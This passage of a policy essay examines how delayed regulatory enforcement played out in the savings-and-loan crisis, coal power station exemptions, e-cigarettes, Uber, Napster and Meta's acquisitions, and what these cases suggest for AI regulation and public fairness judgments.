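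Forbearance may also have helped the wider economy for a time. Hundtofte compared states where regulators closed distressed institutions promptly with states where they did not. Some states had offered a particular type of bank charter since the nineteenth century, and a better-funded insurer covered some of their thrifts. Those states therefore received less forbearance for reasons unrelated to their economies in the 1980s. States with more forbearance had faster house-price growth and more new jobs until 1989. Afterwards they had a deeper property slump, and their output fell by more than 3% relative to other states.

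The clean-up from 1986 to 1995 cost $152.9 billion, of which taxpayers paid $123.8 billion, according to Curry and Shibut's *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*. Delay did not cause all of that cost, since some thrifts were already insolvent when the delay began.

### Taking away the discretion to wait

In 1991 Congress limited regulators' freedom to delay action against weak banks and thrifts. Under prompt corrective action, officials must restrict an institution as its capital falls below set levels. Once its tangible capital drops to 2% of assets, they must normally take control within 90 days. They must also choose the method of closure that costs the insurance fund least.

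In the earlier example, regulators would step in when the thrift had assets of about 102 against deposits of 100. Closing it would cost the insurer little or nothing, and until then the owners would have had something to lose. Officials would no longer have to decide whether the thrift deserved another year, a decision that lobbying and career worries had distorted.

The rule gives up the occasional gain from waiting, such as the one Kane and Yu found for 1986, but regulators at the time could not tell the good years from the bad. A more serious weakness is that officials measure capital from a bank's own accounts, and if those accounts overstate its capital, the rule will take effect too late. Reischauer (1992) pointed out that regulators had closed some thrifts that looked well capitalised and left open others that were insolvent even on paper.

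Ending forbearance also exposed the government to claims for damages. During the crisis, regulators had persuaded healthier companies to take over failing thrifts by letting them count "goodwill", an accounting entry for the amount they paid above the value of the assets, towards their required capital. A 1989 statute restricted the practice, and in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) the Supreme Court held that the government had broken its contracts. FindLaw's *The Continuing Cost of the S&L Crisis* (2001) reports that more than 100 similar cases were pending when an appeals court set aside one thrift's $909 million award in 2001. Some of the thrifts' lawyers thought the cases could cost taxpayers $30 billion to $50 billion. These companies had contracts, unlike the nursing organisation in *Heckler*, which had relied on informal advice and lost.

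### How an exemption kept old power stations running

Congress deliberately gave existing power stations extra time. The Clean Air Act of 1970 and its 1977 amendments set strict limits for new coal-fired boilers but exempted existing ones from those limits unless their owners modified them. New Source Review, a permit system dating from 1977, in effect required a large new boiler to have a scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from the exhaust gas. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites official estimates that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost between $25 million and $150 million to install.

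Legislators expected the exempt boilers to wear out after about 30 years. Senator Howard Baker predicted in the 1970s that most of the older coal stations would close within 5 to 20 years. But by the early 1980s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air*, owners could refurbish boilers to keep them efficient. Refurbishing was cheaper than building a new station with a scrubber, so the exemption gave owners a reason to keep old boilers running. More than 40% of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still running in 2018.

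To measure how much of this the exemption caused, Bialek and colleagues compared exempt boilers with boilers that had to comply, allowing for size, age, location and other sulphur rules. Exempt boilers ran for about 800 more hours a year and were 1.5 percentage points more likely to survive another year. If the difference in survival held steady for twenty years, about a quarter of the exempt boilers still running at the end would otherwise have closed.

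In 1998, the worst year, the extra sulphur dioxide caused up to $65 billion of damage in 2000 dollars, according to the paper's estimate. The paper describes this as a rough calculation, and it depends heavily on the value economists give to a shorter life or a case of asthma. The exemption did less harm in states with strict sulphur rules of their own, so another authority can reduce the harm from one legislature's delay.

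The effects of the delay persisted forty years after the 1977 amendments. Legal Planet's *EPA's Return to Bush-Era Clean Air Act Reforms Sacrifices Agency's* (2019) cites official data showing that more than 80% of coal-fired plants had emission rates above those New Source Review typically required.

### Enforcing the rules after years of tolerance

An owner who modified an old boiler in a way that increased pollution lost the exemption Congress had granted, but routine maintenance did not count as a modification. For years the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) interpreted the maintenance exception broadly. The Center for Progressive Reform, which supports strict regulation, suggests that this leniency helped the old stations last so long.

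In the late 1990s the Clinton administration began investigating power stations that had been upgraded without permits, and in 1999 it began suing several large power companies. The companies replied that officials had long accepted such work as maintenance. In *Why the New Source Review Program Needs Reform*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, Gattuso (2002) accused the EPA of applying "a new and extreme interpretation" since 1996 and of penalising work that made stations safer or more efficient.

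The companies had a reasonable complaint about past penalties, much like that of the firm that had followed the Army Corps's reading of the 1899 refuse law. But they had more warning than they suggested. In 1988 the EPA told Wisconsin Electric Power that replacing major parts of an ageing station was not routine, and a federal appeals court agreed on that point in 1990.

The case against Duke Energy, then the country's third-largest generator of coal power, reached the Supreme Court. Duke argued that a project counted as a modification only if it raised a boiler's hourly pollution. Replacing worn-out parts often let a boiler run for more hours, so its yearly pollution could rise while its hourly pollution stayed the same. In 2007 the Court ruled that the EPA could count yearly emissions. *Bringing New Source Review Back* notes that this closed part of the loophole. The justices left lower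 courts to consider Duke's other complaint, that the agency was challenging some twenty years of accepted practice.

Most of the companies settled. They typically agreed to install scrubbers and other controls or to close boilers, and paid penalties that were small compared with the cost of the equipment. The largest settlement, with American Electric Power in 2007, followed this pattern. Duke settled in 2015, almost fifteen years after the government sued, when most of the disputed boilers had already shut. The settlements reduced future pollution but recovered very little for past pollution. Delay usually limited penalties in court as well.

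Late enforcement gave owners a reason to avoid upgrades, which could bring a demand for a scrubber. Bushnell and Wolfram (2012), in *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations*, found that tougher enforcement led owners to invest less in the stations most at risk of losing their exemption. They found no discernible effect on emissions. In an earlier draft, they also found suggestive evidence that stations lasted longer where environmental rules were strictest, which is consistent with the later findings on boiler survival.

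### Putting a price on delay in AI

Economists could calculate the cost of the thrift crisis because the insurer had to pay the losses in dollars. For the pollution, instruments first measured the sulphur dioxide, then health researchers estimated the illness it caused, and economists put a value on that illness. For most harms from AI, nobody has made even the equivalent of that first measurement. Lost licence fees are an exception, because some publishers sell training licences and their prices offer a starting point. But nobody counts the applicants whom faulty software rejected, and people would disagree about the value of a lost job or lost privacy.

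This gap matters whenever a regulator compares costs. A company can say what retraining a model or withdrawing a product would cost it, while the people harmed can often only describe the harm. The regulator in the earlier worked example knew the practice did harm worth 10 a year. A real regulator may give the harm too little weight because nobody has put a figure on it, and so wait longer than it should.

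Some features of the thrift crisis carry over to AI even where the cost of delay hasn't been priced. An agency short of money and staff will tend to wait regardless of the merits of acting, and its officials may prefer to leave an embarrassing problem to their successors. Companies that pay for licences or test their systems carefully may also lose business to those that do neither, as solvent Texas thrifts lost money to insolvent ones.

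The motive to gamble applies only partly to AI companies. Leading developers have valuable businesses to lose, so they are more like the thrift with assets of 120. But a small company already facing copyright claims that exceed its assets is more like the insolvent thrift. Copying another million books would add little to what it could be made to pay, and might produce a product that saves it.

Prompt corrective action for AI would need a trigger that officials can observe without first measuring harm, such as a missed deadline for safety documents or a serious accident. A missed deadline is harder to dispute, since a developer could contest whether an accident was serious. Such a trigger restrains regulators, but legislators can still change the date, as the EU did with its high-risk rules.

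The lesson of the power stations applies best to AI products that customers keep for a long time. The developer of a popular chatbot replaces its model often to avoid losing customers, so an exemption for the old model would seldom be worth much. But hospitals and employers may keep specialised software for many years. If the law exempts such a system until its maker changes it significantly, as the EU's AI Act generally does, the maker has the same reason as a boiler's owner to put off improvements, including ones that would make the system safer.

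## Five technologies that were regulated late

Economists have estimated the cost of delay for thrifts and power stations, but nobody has done so for most technologies, so the best evidence is the history of particular cases. Electronic cigarettes, laboratory tests, video recorders, ride-hailing apps and Facebook's purchase of Instagram all had years to grow before a regulator or court settled their legal status. Napster, a music-sharing service, had much less time because record companies sued it within months of its launch.

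Founders can run into legal trouble without intending to. *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption* (Biber, Light and colleagues, 2017) uses "policy disruption" for the mismatch between a new kind of business and rules written for an older kind. Guests in a hotel and in an Airbnb both need a way out in a fire, but an inspector can visit a 500-room hotel with full-time staff much more easily than a spare bedroom let for ten days a year.

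Biber and colleagues describe four kinds of mismatch. In an "end-run", a company exploits an ambiguous law, and in an "exemption", it uses a loophole that legislators expressly wrote. A "gap" exists when the old rules do not cover the new business at all. In a "solution", the new business removes the problem that led to the rules, so the rules now only obstruct the new business.

A regulator can block a newcomer, exempt it from the rules, apply the old rules as well as they fit, or write new ones. Biber and colleagues want the law to treat companies alike however they organise their business, unless the public interest justifies a difference. They warn that exempting newcomers will probably put an end to the old rules. They also ask whether established companies deserve compensation. A taxi owner who paid for a licence relied on officials to enforce the law, and a newcomer may likewise rely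 on them not enforcing it.

### Electronic cigarettes

In 2008, soon after e-cigarettes went on sale in the United States, the FDA began turning back imports as unapproved medical products. An importer sued, and in 2010 a federal appeals court held that the FDA could regulate e-cigarettes only as tobacco products unless sellers claimed a medical benefit. The 2009 tobacco law let the agency extend its rules to new products, but it did not extend them to e-cigarettes until 2016.

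The FDA's 2016 rule on e-cigarettes gave companies until August 2018 to apply for permission to keep existing products on sale. In August 2017 the agency moved the deadline to 2022 and said products could stay on the market while it reviewed them. In the government's annual survey, the share of high-school students who had recently vaped rose from about 12% in 2017 to 21% in 2018 and 27.5% in 2019.

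Health organisations and several paediatricians sued the FDA in March 2018. In May 2019 Judge Paul Grimm annulled the extension because the agency had not consulted the public first (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*). He also found that the delay had contributed to the surge in teenage vaping (Tobacco Control Laws, *American Academy of Pediatrics, et al. v. Food and Drug Administration*).

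Judges rarely order the FDA to enforce a law, and FDA Law Blog's *Holidays and Red Herrings* noted that Grimm had gone against a "tidal wave" of decisions. But the FDA had suspended a compulsory review for an entire industry, which is harder to defend than choosing not to act against a few violators.

Grimm had little sympathy for companies that might struggle to apply in time. He wrote that they had long known they would have to apply and that any hardship was "of their own making", a passage quoted in the American Lung Association's *Federal Judge Rules FDA Acted Illegally in Delaying Required Review of E-Cigarettes*. In July 2019 he gave them ten months, until 12 May 2020, according to Truth Initiative's *In Public Health Win, Federal Court Sets 10-Month Deadline for E-Cigarette Makers* (2019). He later extended the deadline to September because of the pandemic.

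Two small companies, Triton and Vapetasia, applied that September to sell sweet-flavoured nicotine liquids with names such as "Killer Kustard Blueberry". In August 2021 the FDA announced that it expected new studies of flavoured products, and it soon refused both applications, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC, d/b/a Triton Distribution*. Howe reports in *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute* that an appeals court called this a "regulatory switcheroo".

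In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out that ruling. Justice Alito wrote that a belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion "is not a 'serious reliance interest'" (quoted in Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes*, 2025). A company that merely expects leniency to continue has a much weaker claim than the DACA immigrants, who had applied to a formal programme and received permits from it.

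The 2017 extension explains only part of the rise in teenage vaping. The jump between the 2017 and 2018 surveys came before the original deadline, so the products would have been on sale anyway. The further rise in 2019 is easier to attribute to the extension, since products whose makers had not applied would otherwise have had to be taken off the market by then. The slow start to federal regulation probably mattered more, since there was no federal minimum age for buying e-cigarettes until 2016, although many states had set their own.

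The delay did the most harm to teenagers who became dependent on nicotine. Companies that applied for permission also lost sales to those that ignored the rules. By January 2025 the FDA had authorised 34 e-cigarettes, none sweet-flavoured, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to E-Cigarette Regulation*. Yet shops still sold unauthorised flavoured vapes, many made in China. By then the share of high-school students who vaped had fallen to about 8%, but a higher legal age, school closures and limits on flavoured cartridges came in the same period as the new deadline, so nobody can credit the fall to the deadline alone.

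### Tests that laboratories design themselves

The FDA reviews testing kits as medical devices when manufacturers sell them to American laboratories. Laboratories can also design and run their own tests. From the 1990s the FDA maintained that these laboratory-developed tests were devices too, but that it would generally not enforce its device requirements for them.

Laboratory-developed tests were once mostly simple ones that hospitals ran for their own patients. Later, companies built national businesses on them, selling genetic and cancer tests to people whose doctors were hundreds of miles from the lab. The FDA proposed closer regulation in 2014 but shelved the plan after the 2016 election. Congress failed to pass a bill on the subject in 2022. In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule that would have phased out its leniency toward the tests over four years. The agency estimated that laboratories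 were offering about 80,000 of them and that compliance would cost more than $1 billion a year.

To limit disruption, the FDA planned to exempt most tests already on sale from advance review. The tests that prompted the rule would largely have been exempt from its main requirement, much as older AI systems will be under the EU's AI Act.

Laboratory groups sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in Texas, Sean Jordan, struck down the rule. He reasoned that a device is a physical product, while a laboratory's test is a professional service. Congress had also set up a separate system for regulating laboratories, which it expanded in 1988. The government did not appeal.

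On that reading, the FDA never had the power, so a rule issued in 1995 would also have been unlawful. Timing could still have mattered, because the FDA's rule came out weeks before *Loper Bright* ended judges' deference to agencies. But Jordan thought the statute was clear, so deference might not have saved the rule.

Nobody knows how many patients received wrong results because the FDA did not intervene. The best-known failure was Theranos, a blood-testing company that in 2016 voided two years of results from its own machines. The agency that certifies laboratories revoked the company's certificate that year, so patients had some protection without the FDA.

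Strict review delayed Covid testing in early 2020. Emergency rules required hospital laboratories to get the FDA's permission before using their own tests, and many could not start testing until the agency relaxed the requirement at the end of February.

### Home video recording

Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in the United States in 1975, and the film studios Universal and Disney sued in November 1976. The courts took more than seven years to settle the case. A trial judge ruled for Sony in 1979, and an appeals court ruled for the studios in 1981. By the time the Supreme Court decided *Sony v. Universal* in January 1984, about one American household in ten owned a video recorder.

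The studios argued that customers who taped films from television infringed copyright and that Sony was responsible for helping them. The justices ruled five to four for Sony. Most owners taped a programme to watch it once, later, and the majority held that this was fair use. The studios admitted that they had not yet suffered any harm, and some producers, including the children's presenter Fred Rogers, were happy for viewers to tape their programmes. Since the recorder had substantial lawful uses, Sony was not liable simply because some buyers might use it unlawfully.

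The recorder's popularity may have made the justices cautious, but it did not make the result inevitable. Their private papers show that after the first hearing, in January 1983, Justice Blackmun was drafting what he expected to be a majority opinion for the studios. The Court then heard the case again, and he dissented.

Even a win for the studios would probably not have removed recorders from American homes. The appeals court that ruled for them had suggested that they might receive royalties instead of a ban. An earlier victory could have brought the studios some money, but they would still have had to show harm, and they had admitted that none had occurred.

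The delay seems to have done little harm in this case. By the late 1980s American studios were earning more from video cassettes than from cinema tickets. If they had obtained a ban in 1977, they might have stifled that business.

### Napster

Napster launched in 1999. Its users kept song files on their own computers, and the company's servers held an index of which users had which songs. To get a song, a user searched the index and copied the file directly from another user.

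Record companies sued Napster in December 1999, about six months after its launch. The service had tens of millions of users by February 2001, when an appeals court held that they were infringing copyright and that the company was probably liable. Unlike most Betamax owners, Napster users kept complete copies of works that record companies were trying to sell. The company also knew about the copying and could block it.

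A judge ordered Napster to keep copyrighted songs off its service. The company could not meet her standard and shut the service down in July 2001, nineteen months after the lawsuit began. It gave up trying to comply and later went bankrupt, according to a court ruling quoted by Barry and Pollman.

File-sharing continued because users moved to programs such as Kazaa and Grokster, which did not depend on a central index. The Supreme Court did not rule against Grokster until 2005. Record companies pursued about 35,000 individuals between 2003 and 2008, many of whom paid thousands of dollars to settle. American music sales fell by about half over the fifteen years after Napster's launch, though economists disagree over how much of the fall file-sharing caused.

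Napster had far more users in 2001 than Sony had customers in 1984, but it lost in court because the legal case against it was stronger. It was also easy to shut down, because a judge could stop the whole service with one order to one company. A judge could stop a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers in the same way, but not a model that anyone can download.

Early enforcement gave record companies some time, which they did little with at first, but it did not lead people to buy CDs again. Apple opened its online music shop in 2003, giving people an easy way to buy single songs from all the major labels.

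### Ride-hailing in four cities

Uber started operating in Poland in 2014, although drivers needed a licence to carry paying passengers there. *Stalling the State* (Mazur and Serafin, 2022) studies how the company avoided the rules for six years. It draws on court records, press reports, parliamentary debates and observation, including in the Cracow courtroom where the city brought cases against drivers.

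Uber told officials that it was not in the transport business. It registered its Polish company as an advertising intermediary and soon changed the registration to business consulting. Road inspectors and the infrastructure ministry disagreed with this, but in 2016 the competition authority praised Uber's effect on consumers and saw no need to intervene.

In 2016, Cracow officials began ordering rides through Uber and fining unlicensed drivers. Uber deactivated the officials' accounts and blocked their credit cards, so a small city office had to keep obtaining new ones. The company also filed requests for the names of the clerks who had taken the rides. Drivers refused the fines on Uber's advice, so the city had to take them to court, where Uber paid for their lawyers.

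One lawyer asked the judge to find out from Uber Poland whether the driver had received the fare. The court adjourned for weeks to wait for an answer, and Uber Poland replied that it was only an advertising company.

In 2017 Poland's infrastructure ministry proposed a law that carried heavy penalties, including the power to block Uber's app, and would still have let cities require drivers to pass an exam. Two deputy prime ministers supported Uber, and in 2018 the US ambassador wrote to the minister to oppose the plan. The law that parliament passed in 2019 required licences but dropped the exam and let drivers use the app instead of a taximeter. Uber asked for more time to prepare, and the waiting period grew from 30 to 90 days. The company complied on 30 September 2020, after a further extension during the pandemic. Its reported number of users in Poland grew from 350,000 in late 2016 to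 4.5 million in 2021.

Mazur and Serafin conclude that stalling helped Uber succeed but was not enough on its own. Jarosław Gowin, one of the deputy prime ministers, had tried to deregulate taxis in 2012 and given up after drivers protested. By letting Uber break the old rules, he got much of what he had wanted without another fight. Some of the delay was therefore a political choice that officials in Cracow could not have overruled by acting faster.

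Uber arrived in Copenhagen in the same year. Danish courts convicted drivers of running an illegal taxi service, and in early 2017 politicians agreed on a taxi law that would require fare meters. Uber left that April, when it claimed about 300,000 riders in Denmark. It returned in 2025 by working with a licensed taxi company. Danish riders lost the service for almost eight years, and some drivers had to pay large fines.

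In 2015, New York Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed limiting Uber's growth. Barry and Pollman describe how Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which showed users a 25-minute wait for a car and directed them to a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan.

The city succeeded in limiting ride-hailing in August 2018, when the council stopped issuing most new licences. By then there were tens of thousands more ride-hailing cars than in 2015. Uber was still popular, but its disadvantages had become obvious. Traffic had slowed, drivers earned less, and several drivers had killed themselves.

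Even so, delay limited what New York could do. The council froze the fleet at its new size rather than shrinking it, and the growth had already hurt taxi owners. The price of a medallion, the permit to run a yellow taxi, had fallen from more than $1 million in 2014 to less than $200,000, and many owners had borrowed heavily to buy one. These owners are the clearest example of the reliance that Biber and colleagues had in mind, and the city did not agree on substantial help with their debts until 2021.

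London's regulator refused to renew Uber's licence in 2017, and more than 600,000 people signed a petition against the decision. Uber kept operating while it appealed. In 2018 a court gave it a new 15-month licence, after it had changed how it reported crimes and managed its business. The regulator won these reforms even though it failed to ban the company, and the short licence kept pressure on Uber.

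### Facebook and Instagram

Facebook agreed to buy the photo-sharing app Instagram for $1 billion in April 2012. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, investigated the deal and voted 5–0 that August to close the case (FTC, 2012). The FTC did not declare the deal lawful in its letters to the companies, and it reserved the right to act later, according to *US clears Facebook deal for Instagram* (2012), a report by the news agency AFP. In 2014 Facebook bought the messaging service WhatsApp for about $19 billion.

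In December 2020 the FTC sued, alleging that Facebook (now Meta) had bought Instagram and WhatsApp to protect a monopoly. Critics accuse the FTC of changing its mind after approving the deals. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks D.C. Circuit to Reject FTC's Implausible Antitrust Accusation Against Meta* (2026) calls this "regulator's remorse". The letters weaken that criticism, but Meta could still point to eight years of investment in Instagram while the FTC did nothing.

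Forty-six states sued Meta over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp and lost because of laches, the rule that bars claims brought after an unreasonable delay. In *State of New York v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2023), the D.C. Circuit used the four-year time limit for antitrust damages as a guide. The states had waited eight years after Meta bought Instagram and six after it bought WhatsApp. Both purchases had been public, and the states had not offered a good reason for waiting.

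The delay had also harmed the company. Facebook had closed its own photo app, Facebook Camera, and partly merged the businesses, so a break-up would have severe consequences that it would not have had earlier. Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of entrenchment defeating a claim. The delay did not stop the FTC, because the Supreme Court has suggested that the federal government may still sue over a merger when others are too late.

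The FTC lost for a different reason. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that the agency had to show that Meta had a monopoly at the time of the ruling, because the FTC was suing under a statute that lets it seek an injunction only against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law.

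By 2025 Meta faced new competition from TikTok, which had arrived in the United States in 2018 and had more than 170 million American users a month. Facebook and Instagram had also changed. Content from friends took up only 17% of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7% of the time they spent on Instagram. Most of the rest went to material from strangers, much of it short videos like TikTok's.

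The result depended on which apps Judge Boasberg counted as Meta's rivals. The FTC wanted to compare Meta with Snapchat and a small network called MeWe. Adding TikTok and YouTube brought Meta's share of users' time down to about 30%. With TikTok but not YouTube, the share was 54%, down from an estimated 58% in 2022. Boasberg noted that courts rarely find a monopoly below about 65%.

The FTC appealed in January 2026, arguing that the court should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the agency sued (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*). That test would have made it harder for Meta to rely on TikTok's later growth.

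The *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics in Support of Reversal* (2026) makes a related criticism, that the judge committed the "cellophane fallacy", named after a 1956 case about plastic wrapping. Suppose a monopolist sells wrapping film for 10, although competition would have kept the price at 5, and foil also costs 10. If the monopolist raises its price to 10.50, many customers will switch to foil. Someone who tests the market this way will conclude that film and foil compete and that there is no monopoly. At the competitive price of 5, an increase to 5.25 would have driven almost nobody away.

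The economists argue that the judge likewise looked at how people switched between apps after Meta's purchases had already weakened competition. They warn that a company could delay a lawsuit until its market had changed and collect monopoly profits in the meantime.

MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) reports that Meta stressed in its August 2026 reply how little of its content now comes from friends. The appeal was still pending in October, when MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reported the FTC's latest arguments.

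An earlier lawsuit would have avoided the argument about TikTok, but the FTC might still have lost. In 2012 Instagram was a two-year-old app, and the agency would have had to predict that it would become a serious rival. In 2021 Boasberg dismissed the FTC's first complaint because the agency had not properly supported its claim that Facebook had a monopoly, and his opinion did not mention TikTok. Even if the FTC had won in 2025, Meta could have argued that a break-up would do more harm than good.

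It is hard to say who the delay harmed. Users had less choice for more than a decade if the FTC is right, but if Meta is right, the main harm was six years of litigation.

### What earlier action might have changed

The effect of delay is difficult to separate from other causes, but the histories support some rough judgments.

| Case | From first objection to main action | What earlier action might have changed | What would probably have stayed the same |
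|---|---|---|---|
| E-cigarettes | 2008 to 2020 | Fewer teenagers using products that nobody had reviewed | Demand for flavours and illegal imports |
| Laboratory tests | 1990s to 2024 | Fewer existing tests to exempt, and a more deferential judge | A statute that may never have covered them |
| Home video | 1976 to 1984 | Possibly a royalty for the studios | Weak evidence of harm |
| Uber in Poland | 2016 to 2020 | Smaller losses for licensed drivers | Ministers who wanted cheaper rides |
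| Instagram | 2012 to 2020 | No laches defence, and no TikTok to compete with | Uncertainty over whether Facebook had a monopoly |

Delay most clearly affected the Instagram cases, because the legal tests depended on time. The states lost because they had waited, and the FTC had to prove a monopoly in a market that had changed since it sued.

Popularity mattered most when elected politicians made the decision. It helped Uber in New York in 2015 and in Poland, but Napster's tens of millions of users did not protect it in court. Popularity also helped less once voters could see the harm, as in New York's 2018 vote.

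The weakness of the law best explains the results on home video and laboratory tests, where the regulator or rights holder might have lost even with prompt action. A company that wins after a long delay may simply have had the better argument.

### The cases that people forget

Famous cases are a poor sample for judging late enforcement because they leave out the services that failed on their own. Suppose that 100 new services each break or test a rule, and a regulator leaves them all alone for five years. Ninety fail for ordinary commercial reasons. The other ten grow large, and the regulator stops four of them. Someone who studies only those ten will conclude that late enforcement fails 60% of the time, although waiting left only six of the 100 services beyond the regulator's control.

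Acting early would have meant bringing 100 cases instead of ten, 90 of them against services that were about to disappear anyway. Whether that would have been worthwhile depends on how much harm the six survivors did, and how much the other 90 did before they failed.

Popularity can also make delay look more harmful than it is. People quickly adopt a service they like, and politicians hesitate to interfere with it. Because popularity causes both late and failed enforcement, the two would tend to occur together even if delay had no effect of its own.

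Successful early enforcement is also easy to overlook. Aereo, a company that streamed broadcast television to subscribers over the internet, started in New York in 2012. Broadcasters sued it almost immediately, and the Supreme Court ruled against it in June 2014. Aereo suspended its service within days and filed for bankruptcy that November. It had fewer than 100,000 subscribers, and few people remember it now. Napster is an unusual example of early enforcement because it had so many users before it closed, which is partly why it is famous.

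A fairer test would start with a list of all the companies that challenged a rule in a given year and follow each one to the end, as DeGennaro and Thomson did with weak thrifts. Such a list would be hard to build because many small companies break rules unnoticed. Without one, these histories can show how delay affects a case, but not how often it does.

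## What tolerance teaches people to expect

New York's mayor gave up his first attempt to limit Uber after thousands of its users complained. Politicians who leave a practice alone often expect this kind of reaction, but complaints organised by a company are poor evidence of what most people think is fair. Surveys and experiments are better evidence, although most cover street trading, prices and music rather than AI.

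### Street vendors and squatters

Many Latin American cities ban or restrict unlicensed street vending, yet vendors fill their pavements. Squatting, or building a home on someone else's land, is also common. In many of these cities, informal building produced a quarter to a half of urban development, according to an interview with the political scientist Alisha Holland in Princeton Alumni Weekly. Holland suspected that officials often could enforce the law but chose not to, whereas people usually blame weak governments with too few police. Princeton University's *Forbearance as Redistribution* (2017) describes how she spent about a year in Bogotá, Lima and Santiago, interviewing officials and politicians and collecting enforcement records.

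*Voting for Forbearance* (Holland, 2015) defines forbearance as "intentional and revocable government leniency toward violations of the law". This excludes a city that cannot enforce the law because it has no inspectors, and a city that has given up the power to punish vendors by legalising vending.

To tell forbearance from weakness, Holland looked for places where the government had the means to act. In *Why all the illegal street vending?*, she reports that Bogotá's police budget grew while operations against vendors fell sharply. The fall began in 2003, when the city's mayors started to draw their strongest support from poor voters. In Lima, where each district elects its own mayor, poor districts carried out fewer operations than rich ones, although they often had more vendors. Poor districts also have less money, so the Lima comparison alone does not rule out weakness. But she found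 the same pattern in Santiago, which has a single well-trained police force. More than two-thirds of the local politicians she interviewed said they avoided enforcement because of its "social costs".

Leniency was worth a lot to the vendors. Those in Lima valued a place on a central street at about $1,560 a year, while the city's largest welfare programme paid poor families about $115. Many poor people had also learned to distrust promises of new benefits, which had mostly gone to workers with formal jobs. A politician who kept the police away offered them something they could have at once.

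Holland tested how voters interpret such offers by surveying 900 people in Bogotá. Interviewers described imaginary candidates for mayor, choosing the descriptions at random. When the candidate promised to clear unlicensed vendors from the streets, 78% thought he was unlikely to promote the interests of the poor. When he promised to leave them alone until the government could offer other jobs, only 33% did. Promising job programmes for unskilled workers did little for a candidate's reputation, since 57% still thought he was unlikely to help the poor.

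The same survey found that people can disapprove of a practice and still oppose the usual way of stopping it.

| | Approve of the practice | Oppose the usual sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed street vending | 30% | 86% oppose confiscating the goods |
| Squatting | 13% | 63% oppose eviction |

Opposition to eviction was 63% when interviewers asked about one family, but 49% when they asked about squatters in general. Sympathy also depended on who was breaking the law. Only 2% of respondents approved of businesses using tax loopholes or paying for less electricity than they consumed, and poor respondents were just as willing as others to punish them.

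Holland surveyed voters only once, after the leniency had begun, so these results do not prove that years of tolerance made people sympathetic. Her theory is mostly the reverse, that politicians tolerate vendors because many voters already sympathise with them. But once people depend on the leniency, it is difficult to end, which Holland calls the "forbearance trap". She found that politicians were more willing to enforce the law when they could offer the people affected housing, jobs or electricity.

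### When the usual terms become the fair terms

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, give a reason why long tolerance might change what people consider fair. In 1984 and 1985, interviewers telephoned randomly chosen residents of Toronto and Vancouver and described something a business had done. In one story, a shop raised the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm, and 82% of respondents called this unfair.

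Respondents seemed to judge a change against the terms they regarded as normal, usually the most recent price, wage or rent. The economists call these terms the "reference transaction". They tested the idea with pairs of similar stories, never reading both versions to the same person. Between 98 and 130 people answered each question.

| What the business did | Share calling it unfair |
|---|---|
| Cut a current employee's pay from $9 to $7 an hour because other shops now paid $7 | 83% |
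| Paid a replacement $7 an hour after the $9 employee left | 27% |
| Charged $200 above the list price for a scarce car | 71% |
| Ended a $200 discount on a scarce car | 42% |
| Cut wages by 10% | 61% |
| Cancelled an annual bonus of 10% | 20% |

In the first pair, the employer pays $7 for the same work either way, but only the current employee loses something he already had. Many people would probably judge new regulations similarly, and accept strict rules for newcomers more readily than for established companies. Kaplow and Shavell disagreed about whether grandfathering is efficient, but these answers suggest it would often be popular even when inefficient.

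Kahneman and colleagues write that the usual terms become the benchmark because they are normal, "not necessarily because" they are just. Citing psychological research, they suggest that people come to accept almost any stable arrangement because they stop thinking of alternatives. Terms that once seemed unfair can then become the standard by which people judge any change. Kahneman and colleagues' surveys do not show this happening, because they did not follow the same respondents over time. Herz and Taubinsky (2018), in *What Makes a Price Fair?*, later provided experimental support for the idea that market experience shapes what people think is fair.

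People are less likely to treat an arrangement as the benchmark if its terms are explicitly temporary. Regulators can therefore easily limit the expectations they create by announcing an end date when they first decide not to enforce a rule. Ending leniency on that date should then seem more like cancelling a discount than raising a price. The warning works only if it reaches people and they believe it. Marijuana investors went ahead despite the disclaimers in the Justice Department's memoranda, and companies may doubt the EU's new dates for high-risk AI because legislators have already moved the deadlines once.

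Applying these surveys to AI training requires caution. They concerned prices, wages and rents, not lawbreaking, and Kahneman and colleagues deliberately left out cases in which people disputed the fairness of the usual terms. They expected the most disagreement where people could choose between benchmarks. A novelist may compare an AI company's conduct with the licence fees that publishers pay, while a student may compare the loss of a chatbot with the years in which it was available. They could agree that nobody should suddenly impose a loss on someone else but disagree about which of them was suffering one.

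### Users who are no longer neutral

In *Technology and uncertainty* (2009), the legal scholar Ben Depoorter made a similar argument about copyright. He argued that lawmakers wait because nobody can know at first how a new copying technology will affect the economy. Copyright law also relies on broad standards, such as fair use, that courts can apply only case by case. Meanwhile, people start using the technology and come to feel entitled to it. By the time a court rules the use illegal, they feel the ban as a loss, and their resistance makes the law harder to enforce.

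The resistance can also affect how the law develops. Copyright owners who lose patience with the courts put technical locks on their works, and users learn to break them. Judges who hesitate to extend old rules leave the matter to Congress, where interest groups have more influence and compromise may take years. That gives users still more time to get used to the practice.

The Supreme Court rarely ends this kind of uncertainty. Yelderman (2023) found that fewer than 15% of the Court's recent copyright cases involved any technology developed after Congress passed the relevant law.

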